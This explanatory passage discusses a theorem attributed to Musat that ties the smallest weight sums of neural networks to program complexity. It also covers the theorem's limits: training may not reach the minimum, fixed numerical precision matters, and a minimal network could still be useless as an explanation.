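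A network that reaches this minimum contains no leftover initialization, because every unnecessary weight would increase the sum. But the approximation becomes accurate only for very large programs. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, while Musat's construction uses about 375,000 just to store the program.

The theorem describes the best possible weights, not the path that gradient descent takes, so it does not show that ordinary training reaches the minimum. Musat lists this as a limitation. No training algorithm could reach the minimum for every function, because that would give a way to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can do reliably. During cleanup, training drifts only toward smaller weights nearby, so it can stop at a solution far from the smallest.

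Fixed precision is also essential. In the a + b example, ordinary weight decay penalizes (1.5, 1.5) less than (3, 0), because spreading a value over more weights reduces the sum of squares. In Musat's networks, every nonzero weight has a magnitude of at least δ, which limits this spreading. Real training uses such fine numerical precision that almost nothing limits spreading, so a network with small weights can still have many nonzero ones.

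Even the smallest possible network might be useless as an explanation. Like the short program for AlphaZero's weights, it could store only the rules and the learning algorithm, then repeat the entire training run before choosing each move.
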